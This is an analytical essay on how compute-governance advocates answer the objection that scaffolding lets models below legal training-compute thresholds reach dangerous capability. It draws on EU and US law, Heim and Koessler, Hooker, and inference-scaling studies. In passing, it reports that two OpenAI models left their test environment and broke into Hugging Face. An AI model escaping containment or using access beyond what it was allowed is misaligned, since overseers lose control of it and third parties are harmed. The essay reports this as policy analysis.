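# How compute-governance advocates answer the objection that scaffolding bypasses compute thresholds

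## Compute thresholds and the objection from scaffolding

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, written into law, above which the developer of an AI model takes on extra duties, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model for dangerous abilities. Thresholds are measured in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while the model learns from data. They are part of compute governance, the wider practice of steering AI through the chips and data centres it depends on. The European Union, California and New York have each adopted a threshold, and the United States federal government had one until January 2025.

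Critics have long argued that training compute is the wrong quantity to count. One version of this objection concerns scaffolding, the software around a model that plans steps, calls tools and passes work between copies of the model. If good scaffolding can make a small model as capable as a large one, a developer could deploy a dangerous system without any model in it exceeding the legal compute threshold.

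### What the laws count, and why

The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. It measures a quantity. A chip's speed is a different thing, the number of such operations it performs each second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 running for a week performs

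312 × 10^12 × 604,800 ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

At that rate, about 53,000 of these chips would take a week to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Real training runs fall well short of top speed. At 40 per cent of it, 10,000 chips would take about three months. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for such a run cost $7 million in 2024, and that a 10^26 FLOP run cost $70 million. These estimates use prices they admit are optimistic, and exclude staff and earlier experiments.

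The case for basing legal thresholds on training compute rests first on scaling laws, which come from experiments showing that a model's prediction error falls predictably as its training compute grows. Lower error tends to bring more capability, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if many people rely on it and it fails. Training compute is also practical to measure. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and already have to in order to budget for the run. A cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's code or data. And because compute costs money, a high threshold spares start-ups and university groups.

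Heim and Koessler add that training compute is hard to game. A developer might be able to lower a model's score on a particular test without making the model less capable, but cutting training compute makes the model worse. They say this holds "for a given model architecture and training algorithm". Scaffolding is neither of these, so a developer can use it to change what the finished product can do while keeping the architecture, algorithm and training compute fixed.

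| Law | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Rules apply since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Takes effect in January 2027 |

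The EU threshold has the most immediate effect. The EU AI Act's *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, these rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later.

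Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the figure when technical progress makes that necessary, but it has not yet done so. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, with tens of models expected to pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had made no commitment. The EU amended the Act in July, but the changes that the law firm Cooley highlights are later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibited practices and various simplifications. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a comparison of threshold regimes dated September, still gives the figure as 10^25. The pressure on the Commission came mostly from a worry that the threshold would soon catch too many models, whereas the scaffolding objection is about the models it misses.

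Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order was meant for future models, and as of July 2024 no company had officially reported one above the general threshold. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office. The two state laws adopted the 10^26 figure and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A small firm that builds an agent on another company's model meets neither the compute threshold nor the revenue threshold.

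### The two papers

Two papers from 2024 contain most of the threshold advocates' reply. The earlier and broader one, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), was published on 14 February. Girish Sastry was then at OpenAI and Lennart Heim at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford. Their seventeen co-authors included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning. The paper covers compute governance as a whole and argues that chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms because they are physical objects, are easy to detect and count, and come from a handful of suppliers. Reporting of training compute is one of about a dozen policies it explores.

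A note on the first page of that paper says that being an author "does not imply agreement with every claim". The introduction adds that the nineteen authors differ significantly over which of the policies, if any, would be desirable.

The second paper is narrower and bears more directly on the objection. Heim published an earlier version alone. The August 2024 version, written with Leonie Koessler, a colleague at the same institute, covers what thresholds are good for and what they should never be used to decide. It is partly a reply to the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who had argued earlier that year that thresholds were a shortsighted way to manage risk.

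Neither paper sets out to answer an objection specifically about scaffolding. Heim and Koessler write of "post-training enhancements", meaning anything that improves a model after pre-training, the first and largest training run. They explain the term with the examples of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, both of which are further training. But they also discuss finished products such as ChatGPT, and for the size of the gains they rely on a 2023 survey by Tom Davidson and colleagues that counts scaffolding as an enhancement. Sastry and colleagues also give fine-tuning and human feedback as their examples of enhancement. The summary of their paper lists ways in which compute governance might fail, including better algorithms, small specialised models with dangerous abilities, and deliberate evasion, but does not list scaffolding separately. Their views on scaffolding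 must therefore be partly inferred from what both papers say about the wider class of enhancements, and this inference is safer for some arguments than for others.

### Model, system and scaffold

Suppose a company wants a model to be better at finding faults in software. It could fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of faulty programs and their repairs. This changes the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, and uses some additional training compute.

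The company could instead leave the weights alone and write a scaffold. The scaffold might prompt the model for a plan, run whatever code the model proposes, return the error messages and prompt it to try again, while a second copy of the model checks the first copy's work. This involves no training, but it uses inference compute, the computation needed to run a trained model, and can use a lot of it because every step is another call to the model. Scaffolding and inference compute are still separate, since someone can use more inference compute with hardly any scaffold, for instance by letting a model reason for longer or by generating a hundred answers and keeping the best.

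In a footnote, Heim and Koessler distinguish the "model", meaning the weights and source code, from the "system", meaning everything beyond that, including calls to other models and to outside services. They add that there is no agreed boundary between the two and that regulators should supply one. On their definition, a scaffold is part of the system, and every threshold in the table applies to the model.

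Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a set of slides for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), writes that one task can involve hundreds of calls to a model, and that aggregate inference compute can far exceed training compute. That is plausible for a popular product over its lifetime, but a single task uses far less compute than training. Running a model takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of a word. DeepSeek-R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, uses about 37 billion parameters at a time. A heavy job of ten million tokens would therefore take some 7 × 10^17 FLOP, or more if the contexts are long. Caparelli Piochi puts the model's training compute at 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about five million times as much. If anything, this supports the objection more strongly than the point on the slides does, because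 one harmful use of a scaffolded model could take so little compute that it would be hard to distinguish from a data centre's ordinary traffic.

### The objection in steps

Critics usually go straight from the fact that thresholds ignore scaffolding to the conclusion that thresholds fail. Set out in full, the argument needs more than that:

1. A compute threshold counts the operations spent on training a model and ignores those spent on running it.
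2. Scaffolding can make a model more capable without adding to its training compute.
3. The gain can be large enough to give a sub-threshold model, one whose training compute is below the legal line, a dangerous capability once it has its scaffold.
4. No other rule would bring the combination to a regulator's attention.
5. So a dangerous system can come into use unseen.

The first premise holds for scaffolding. The laws differ on whether fine-tuning counts towards the total, but Ansari compared the EU Act, the American order and Britain's emerging code of practice and found that none of them mentions inference. Few people would dispute the second premise either. In Ansari's version of the objection, a base model with modest abilities becomes a powerful agent when it runs in a loop with tools and a lasting memory, and the capability is then "in the scaffolding as much as the model".

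The third is an empirical claim about size, and it is much harder to establish. Ansari suggests that a capability which needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that samples and reasons at length, but offers this as an illustration, without measurements. Caparelli Piochi cites a real case, DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with about a third of the compute at which the EU's presumption begins and still matched the reported performance of o1, then one of OpenAI's best models. R1 shows that near-frontier ability can appear below the threshold, but it is weak evidence about scaffolding because it learned to reason at length through further training, which changed its weights. OpenAI also has not published o1's training compute, so nobody outside the company can say how large a gap R1 closed.

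The fourth premise, a claim about law, is too strong as stated for Europe. Article 51 lets the Commission decide on its own to classify a model as posing systemic risk, regardless of training compute, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of models above the compute threshold. However, someone has to notice the model first, and the decision classifies the model rather than the scaffold, which may have been built by a downstream developer (a person or firm that builds on a model another organisation trained).

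Caparelli Piochi also describes a hypothetical case that combines all the premises. A base model below the threshold is given the ability to run code and search the web. Tested alone, with an ordinary allowance of inference compute, it scores below the level at which evaluators would call it dangerous. Deployed as a cybersecurity agent, the same model, with its weights unchanged, works in a loop. It surveys a target for weak points, tries out attacks, looks up newly disclosed software flaws, and repeats the process using what it has learned.

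This case involves two failures. The threshold gave nobody a duty to test the model, and when somebody tested it anyway, the test missed the danger because the model didn't have its tools. A lower threshold might fix the first failure but would not fix the second. The slides also don't specify who built the agent. It could have been the model's developer, a security company with honest customers, or a criminal with a downloaded copy of the weights, and a rule that works on one of these may be useless against another. The slides report no experiment in which a real sub-threshold model made this jump, so the case shows how scaffolding could bypass a threshold but not how often that would happen.

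Advocates of thresholds have three answers to a case like this. The first is that a threshold only selects models for closer scrutiny, so missing one does not refute the case for thresholds. The second is that enhancements can improve a model only so much, so a regulator can allow for them by setting the threshold lower. The third is that other rules should cover changes made after training.

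## First answer: a threshold selects models for scrutiny and does not measure risk

Heim and Koessler agree with the critics that training compute is a poor measure of risk. They call it a "very crude proxy for risk" because none of the three correlations connecting the two is strong.

Compute correlates with loss, the model's prediction error. The scaling laws make this the best-supported link, though they describe patterns in past models and could stop holding. Loss correlates with capability, but less smoothly. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and some abilities seem to arrive in jumps. How sudden a jump looks depends partly on the scoring, since a maths test that gives no credit for nearly right answers can make steady improvement look sudden. Capability correlates with risk, but risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want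 to misuse it, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with an attack or a failure.

Correlation tends to weaken with each step in such a chain. Suppose, for illustration, that the three correlations were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If every relationship were linear, and each quantity depended on the earlier ones only through the one just before it, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.5. Scaffolding weakens the link between loss and capability in particular, because it makes the finished system more capable without changing the model's training compute or loss.

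### Cheap duties for a crude measure

Heim and Koessler's solution is to make very little depend on the measure. They divide the design of a rule for general-purpose models into five questions:

1. Which risks should the rule counter?
2. Which models could pose those risks?
3. Which metrics correspond to features of those models?
4. At what value of the metric do models start to pose the risks?
5. What should the rule require of models above that value?

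A rough metric such as training compute will pick out some harmless models, so the requirements it triggers should burden developers little and be easy to reverse. Notifying a regulator about a harmless model means some paperwork for the developer, whereas keeping the model off the market could lose the developer its whole investment. Heim and Koessler would therefore have a compute threshold trigger notification, evaluations and a risk assessment, and use the results to decide which safety measures the developer must take. They would require a few precautions from the start, such as guarding the weights against theft, as long as the developer can drop them if the model turns out to be safe.

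Heim and Koessler read the EU AI Act as mostly using its threshold to select models for scrutiny. A provider whose model crosses the threshold can try to show, under Article 52(2), that it poses no systemic risk. But the Act also obliges every provider above the threshold to reduce risks and secure its model, so compute alone seems to decide which models need mitigation. Heim and Koessler wanted the codes of practice, the detailed guidance under the Act, to vary these duties according to what evaluations find.

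Other regulators already work in two stages. When the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risk, it first checks whether contaminants exceed a certain concentration, and carries out a thorough assessment only if they do. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they average 45 million monthly users in the EU. These are good precedents for a simple first test, but training compute has a weakness that neither metric shares, since it stays the same when someone builds a hacking agent around a model. The concentration of a contaminant directly affects the harm it does. A platform's user count rises with its influence, so a regulator that passes over a small platform can catch it later.

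Regulators could instead filter models by a metric more closely tied to risk than compute is. Heim and Koessler compare eleven metrics, and their first-pass ratings of four of them are roughly as follows.

| Metric | How well does it track risk? | Measurable before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Can a developer game it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | Yes | Yes | With difficulty |
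| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | No | Partly | Fairly easily |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | No | Partly | To some extent |
| Risk estimates | High | Yes, but unreliably | Partly | To some extent |

Capability evaluations test what a model can do. They can't easily prove that a model lacks an ability, small changes in a prompt can change the result, and a company can pick the tests that suit it. Effective compute is the training compute that a given performance would have required if algorithms had not improved. Researchers have not agreed on which measure of performance to use. Risk estimates address the likelihood and severity of harm directly, but with so little history to go on, they depend heavily on expert judgement and can leave out whole scenarios.

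An evaluator can, at least in principle, apply all three alternatives to a model with its scaffold attached, an advantage that the ratings leave out. They fail as a first filter because of cost and, for evaluations and effective compute, timing. A regulator cannot test a model that does not exist yet, and testing every finished model would defeat the purpose of a filter.

### Hooker's critique and the reply

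Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, Cohere For AI, published *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* in July 2024, between the May and August versions of Heim and Koessler's paper. Hooker (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and is changing too quickly, for a fixed number to be useful. Scaling laws predict loss, but regulators need to predict dangerous abilities, which researchers have a poor record of doing. No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 rather than another figure.

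Much of Hooker's evidence comes from small models. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, the best daily scores of models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from an average of about 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon, with 180 billion. These results are evidence about size more than about compute, because a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a larger one trained on less. The newer models also had better data and methods.

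Hooker comes closest to the scaffolding objection when discussing systems. Products often pass work through several models in sequence or give an agent tools, so the risk comes from the whole system. Hooker points out that no regulator had said whether the compute of all the models in a system should count towards the threshold. Counting it all would do little to address scaffolding. An agent that runs fifty copies of one model involves only one training run, so the total would stay the same. A scaffold that combined two different sub-threshold models could have at most twice the training compute of the larger one.

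Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy brief based on Hooker's essay, predicts that a growing number of models well below the compute threshold will be more capable than models above it, yet face less oversight. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), a survey of enforcement methods, repeats the criticism that thresholds miss techniques that use more compute when a model runs.

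Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay "lacks nuance" about the features of training compute and the job thresholds should do, and that it misdescribes existing laws. They have a point about the job of thresholds. Hooker objects that a threshold assigns the same risk to two models with equal compute even if only one has had safety training. Under a two-stage rule, both models get the same initial scrutiny, and the evaluation that follows is supposed to tell them apart. The two sides largely agree about compute as a measure of risk. Heim and Koessler cite Hooker when they call compute a crude proxy, and Hooker's acknowledgements thank Heim for comments on earlier drafts.

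The main disagreement is over what should replace a fixed line. Hooker proposes an index that combines compute with other measures, including tests for specific dangers, and would direct scrutiny each year at roughly the top 5 to 10 per cent of models. Such an index could pick out a small model with alarming test scores. But someone would have to test the small models to rank them, and a model tested without its scaffold might not score alarmingly. Heim and Koessler hold that any first filter must use something regulators can measure easily and early, which at present excludes capability tests.

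Hooker's relative threshold would at least keep the workload steady. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. The Commission could reduce the number it has to review by raising the threshold, but each increase would remove more models from scrutiny.

### The models a filter misses

The filter argument handles false alarms well. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, an evaluation can show that it is harmless and the extra duties can end. But a dangerous model below the threshold, such as the one behind the cybersecurity agent, never reaches the evaluation stage, so better evaluations would not catch it. If a fifth of all dangerous systems ran on models below the threshold, the two stages together would miss that fifth even if evaluators recognised every dangerous model they examined.

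So advocates cannot defend a threshold just by calling it a filter. Judging a filter requires knowing what share of dangerous systems it misses and what it would cost to catch them. Neither Hooker nor Heim and Koessler estimate that share. Heim and Koessler do acknowledge that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, which they expect other regulation to address "partially".

In Europe the most direct remedy is the Commission's power to designate models below the line, under Article 51(1)(b) of the EU AI Act. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, a passage from the Act's preamble, presents this power as a complement to the threshold. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider:

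- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- its capabilities;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end users.

The capabilities criterion covers the model's autonomy and the tools it can access, so the Commission could take a scaffold into account. Designation therefore suits the cybersecurity agent better than the threshold does. If the list proves too narrow, the European Commission's *Article 52* lets the Commission revise it without a new law. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new reasons.

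Finding a risky model below the threshold is difficult. Two of the seven criteria concern popularity, and a hacking agent may have only a handful of users. *Recital 113*, another part of the preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes two sources of information. These are alerts from the scientific panel and monitoring by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office has since added channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. The office sent its first formal questions on 24 August. Providers whose models pose systemic risk received an additional set,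 so the basic questions give the office some information about models below the threshold.

An incident in July suggests how easily the office could miss one. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report on the Chinese business news site Yicai. If the EU learns this way about an incident at one of the world's largest developers, it is unlikely to learn sooner about an incident at an obscure one.

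By early December 2026, four months after enforcement began, there was no confirmed public case of the Commission designating a model under Article 51(1)(b), though it may have done so without an announcement. Designation would also come too late for models whose weights developers had already released for download. It could still impose duties on those developers, but it could not recall the copies.

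Rules on applications also cover smaller models, because they depend on what a system does, not on how much compute went into it. Heim and Koessler point to the AI Act's bans on certain practices and its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and public services. These would apply to a scaffolded system built on even the smallest model. But the high-risk rules mainly address harms like discrimination, and an agent for breaking into computer networks does not resemble the uses listed above. These rules have also been delayed. According to 高, they now start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported in June that banks welcomed the extra time.

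Liability and criminal law have the widest coverage, and Heim and Koessler say that these should "of course" not depend on compute thresholds. A victim could sue the security company that sold a careless hacking agent, and a prosecutor could charge the criminal who used one. But both could act only after the damage was done, and a criminal who has downloaded the weights may be impossible to identify. Heim and Koessler argue that for irreversible, large-scale harm, society needs measures that work in advance. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article that also treats thresholds as a filter, suggests that courts might use training compute as a sign that harm was foreseeable. A company sued over a scaffolded small model could then argue in its defense that so little compute gave it no reason to expect harm.

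The advocates also have an argument from timing, and it seems to me stronger than any of these legal remedies.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* accepts that small models sometimes beat large ones, but notes that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. New dangers should therefore appear first in models above the threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that responsible developers at the frontier could use the time before the same abilities spread to build understanding and defences. Regulators who had seen large models learn to break into networks would know to look for that skill in smaller ones, and software companies would have had time to fix their products. The threshold would still miss the cybersecurity agent, but these preparations could make the agent less dangerous when it arrives.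 How much time they have depends on how close a scaffold can bring a small model to the abilities of a much larger one.

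## Second answer: enhancements have limits, and thresholds can allow for them

Heim and Koessler think that scaffolds and other enhancements close only a modest part of the gap. They estimate that post-training enhancements improve a model at most as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A regulator who expects a gain of that size can plan for it, and Heim and Koessler make four claims about how to do so.

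A regulator should choose the threshold based on how finished systems such as ChatGPT perform, rather than the bare model, since people will use the finished systems. On this view, 10^25 FLOP is the right figure if GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra, with everything their developers have added, should be supervised. Choosing 10^26 implied a judgment that no 2024 model was worrying, even when enhanced.

Enhancements invented after a regulator sets a threshold could make a model more dangerous than it seemed at the time. The regulator can allow for this by lowering the threshold by a safety buffer "of an order of magnitude or so". A fixed buffer makes sense only if the gains from enhancements are limited, and Heim and Koessler expect them to be for the foreseeable future. They think enhancements are unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" several generations of scaling and match models trained with orders of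 magnitude more compute. Some enhancements also work better on larger models, so if everyone can use such a scaffold, the ranking of models would stay much the same.

### Who reaches a dangerous capability first

The point about ranking has an older source. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, modelled what happens as training gets cheaper. A developer invests i dollars. Hardware turns the dollars into operations (a function f_h), and algorithms turn the operations into performance (a function f_a), so that

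p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both functions improve every year, so reaching a given performance costs less over time (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). Small developers reach the performance that the leaders used to have, but by then the leaders, with the same improvements and more money, have advanced further.

Sastry and colleagues rely on this model when they argue that a small number of actors will keep building the most capable systems as long as scaling keeps improving performance. In this model, a scaffold that anyone can download would act much like a better algorithm. Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year, and at that rate a 20-fold increase takes a little over two years. So a scaffold equivalent to 20 times more training compute would let a developer with the frontier compute budget of two years ago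 match this year's best model without a scaffold, but not this year's best model with the same scaffold.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that how reassuring this is depends on whether relative or absolute capability matters. The lead matters a lot when AI is used to defend networks against attacks by other AI. But a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is no safer because a better model exists elsewhere. For harms like that, the lead only gives regulators time to prepare, and Pilz and colleagues say that overseeing the largest investors in compute helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time". They suggest using leading models to find software vulnerabilities before weaker models can be used to exploit them, but warn that in biotechnology the attacker may keep the advantage even against a defender with a superior model.

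The argument also assumes that the leaders try the dangerous scaffold first. An outsider could well find out before they do what a particular arrangement of tools can do, because a single programmer can write a scaffold without the huge budget needed to train a frontier model.

### Where the 5x to 20x range comes from

Heim and Koessler's figures come largely from Davidson, Denain and colleagues' *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), which uses a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, to compare techniques that improve different things. The gain is C′/C, where C is the training compute of a model that reaches a given score with the enhancement, and C′ is the estimated training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the same score.

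The estimates come mostly from published papers, with no new experiments. The usual method was to find a small enhanced model that beat a larger plain one, which shows that the gain is at least the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's. Many of the figures are therefore minimums.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | None in translation; over 20 in factual knowledge and maths | Unchanged |
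| Prompting to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | About 10 times |
| Agent scaffold that searches through possible actions (LATS) | Over 10 on a coding test | About 80 times |
| Second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | About 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on human feedback (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language tests | Unchanged |

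Most of the techniques exceeded 5x, and some exceeded 20x. Heim and Koessler write "up to" 5x to 20x, which presents these lower bounds as an upper limit.

There are still reasons to doubt the highest estimates. The 3,900 figure is based on human raters' preferences, which the fine-tuning was meant to satisfy. One extrapolation gave a gain of 1.2 million on a maths benchmark, and Davidson and colleagues say that some of their estimates from this method look implausibly high. A huge gain can also mean that extra training hardly improves performance on that test. Some of the large models in the comparisons had been trained on too little data for their size, which made the small ones look better by comparison. When the team repeated the step-by-step estimate with newer models, the gains were smaller.

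Davidson and colleagues' survey gives no figure for most scaffolds, because the ratio has no meaning when a bare language model cannot do the task. Such a model cannot browse the web or run code, and no amount of training compute would make up for that. The range that Heim and Koessler cite therefore rests mainly on fine-tuning, prompting and ways of choosing between answers, in models that are now at least three years old.

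The survey does support their claim about larger models. Step-by-step prompting usually helped more as models grew, and small models struggled to learn to use tools. But even the largest model in the step-by-step experiments, Google's PaLM, was well below every threshold in the current laws, so a model can be big enough to benefit from these techniques without reaching any of them. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens of text. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the EU threshold.

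### How large the buffer would have to be

Take a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. With an enhancement worth 5x it performs like a plain model trained with

5 × 2 × 10^24 = 10^25 FLOP,

and with one worth 20x like a plain model trained with

20 × 2 × 10^24 = 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

The smaller gain, a factor of 5, raises the model's effective compute from 2 × 10^24 operations to the EU threshold of 10^25. The larger gain, a factor of 20, raises it to four times that threshold. For legal purposes, the model's compute is still 2 × 10^24. Reaching the American figure of 10^26 would take a gain of 50.

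On one test, a scaffolded model below the EU threshold has already outperformed an unscaffolded model above it. Davidson and colleagues estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 with about 2 × 10^24 FLOP and GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^25. In the LATS scaffold, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. GPT-4 had no scaffold and only a few worked examples in its prompt, so the result doesn't show which model would win on equal terms.

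Suppose a regulator is worried about what a plain model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do. A tenfold buffer lowers the threshold to 10^24 FLOP, which covers the model in the example. But if a twentyfold gain is possible, a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP can also reach the worrying level while staying below the threshold. The buffer therefore has to be as large as the largest gain.

The requirement is easier to meet if the regulator set the threshold by evaluating finished systems, as Heim and Koessler recommend, because the threshold then already accounts for the enhancements available at the time. If those enhancements were equivalent to five times the training compute and later ones reach 20 times, the buffer only has to cover the fourfold difference, so a tenfold buffer is more than enough.

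The existing laws do not obviously contain such a buffer. The EU threshold of 10^25 is about the amount of compute used to train the leading models when legislators chose it. Lowering it to 10^24 would put it in a range that Heim and Koessler call "very cautious" and most likely to burden harmless models, and a 2025 proposal would have raised it instead. The American threshold is ten times higher and may leave even less room, depending on what a 10^26 model can do that a 10^25 model cannot.

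### Exchanging training for inference

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, challenges the idea that a buffer of one order of magnitude could be enough. He gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference compute than usual and performs at the level of a 10^27 model. Davidson and colleagues estimate that going from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 65 times more training compute, so a thousandfold gain would be worth more than one and a half such steps. Heim and Koessler thought this kind of leapfrogging unlikely.

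Using 10,000 times more inference would be prohibitive for a chatbot with millions of users, but it is feasible for a single task, which needs little compute to begin with. A 10^24 FLOP model trained on the standard ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter has about 90 billion parameters, so a thousand-token answer takes about 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP. Ten thousand times that is 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP, or roughly a hundredth of what one A100 chip can do in a week at top speed. Ord expects the first threat to come from somebody spending very heavily on a few important tasks.

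*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, August 2026) tested the idea on public data. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The ban would be much less effective if a little extra inference could make a permitted model as capable as a forbidden one.

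The analysis combines test scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models, with training compute estimates from the research group Epoch AI. It covers four benchmarks in science, mathematics, general expert knowledge and reasoning over long documents. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the runs by training compute and by tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. To score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with around 10^25 FLOP needed about 111,000 tokens, while models trained with around 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million.

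Ruiloba Portilla describes this as exchanging 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute for one order of magnitude of training compute. The token counts differ by a factor of 14, which is about 1.2 orders. Counting tokens also overstates the extra inference compute, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. If the larger model had three times as many active parameters, the smaller one would need only about five times as much inference compute.

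Either figure is close to Ord's, which is 10,000 times more inference compute in place of 1,000 times more training compute, or 1.3 orders of magnitude of inference for each order of training. Replacing the same amount of training would take about 16,000 times more inference at Ruiloba Portilla's stated rate, and about 3,000 times more at the rate the token counts imply. These rates are also consistent with an older rule of thumb from Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), that each technique for trading one kind of compute against the other saves around one order of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats that conclusion, and Ruiloba Portilla puts the extra inference required in Villalobos and Atkinson's work at one to two orders of magnitude.

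The disagreement is about how far the exchange can go. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores stop rising after a certain number of tokens in every period, and models with more training compute score higher at any given token budget. That counts against a jump from 10^24 to 10^27. Ord accepts that plateaus exist and that extra compute can't get past them with current techniques, but points out that developers keep moving them. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, too, the token count at which scores peak has grown over time on most of the benchmarks.

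The data are limited. The GPQA comparison spans one order of magnitude of training compute, and Ord's example spans three. The training compute figures for most closed models are estimates, and the groups mix models of different ages, so some of the apparent effect of compute may come from better methods.

The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling, where a program generates many attempts and filters out the failures. Davidson and colleagues report an example from AlphaCode, a system that Google DeepMind built for programming contests. A version with 300 million parameters and a million attempts per problem beat one with 9 billion parameters and a thousand attempts, although the larger model had used 100 times more training compute. Extra attempts made up for two orders of magnitude of training compute, at a rate of 1.5 orders of magnitude more attempts for each one. Repeated sampling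 works best when checking each attempt by computer takes little compute. This is often true of breaking into a network, because it is clear whether an exploit worked, so the plateaus on science questions may be a poor guide to the cybersecurity agent.

A comparison of two OpenAI models gives mixed support to the claim that larger models benefit more. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger took nine times more compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in customer-service conversations, the smaller model gained more. In general, the larger model's advantage was greatest on the harder tests.

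### What a scaffold adds to the same model

Inference compute is only part of what a scaffold supplies. Davidson and colleagues suggested measuring a scaffold's whole effect by comparing different scaffolds on the same model, but they had almost no data. By 2026 several groups had made such comparisons.

The measured effect of scaffolding varies widely. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing faults in real software, switching scaffolds moved the score by up to 11 per cent for GPT-5 and 15 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. *The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026) collects 64 cases in which the same model ran in two scaffolds, with a median difference of 15.6 percentage points and a maximum of 48. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran a smaller but more controlled test of two models in three scaffolds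 on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by no more than 8 points. The number of tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

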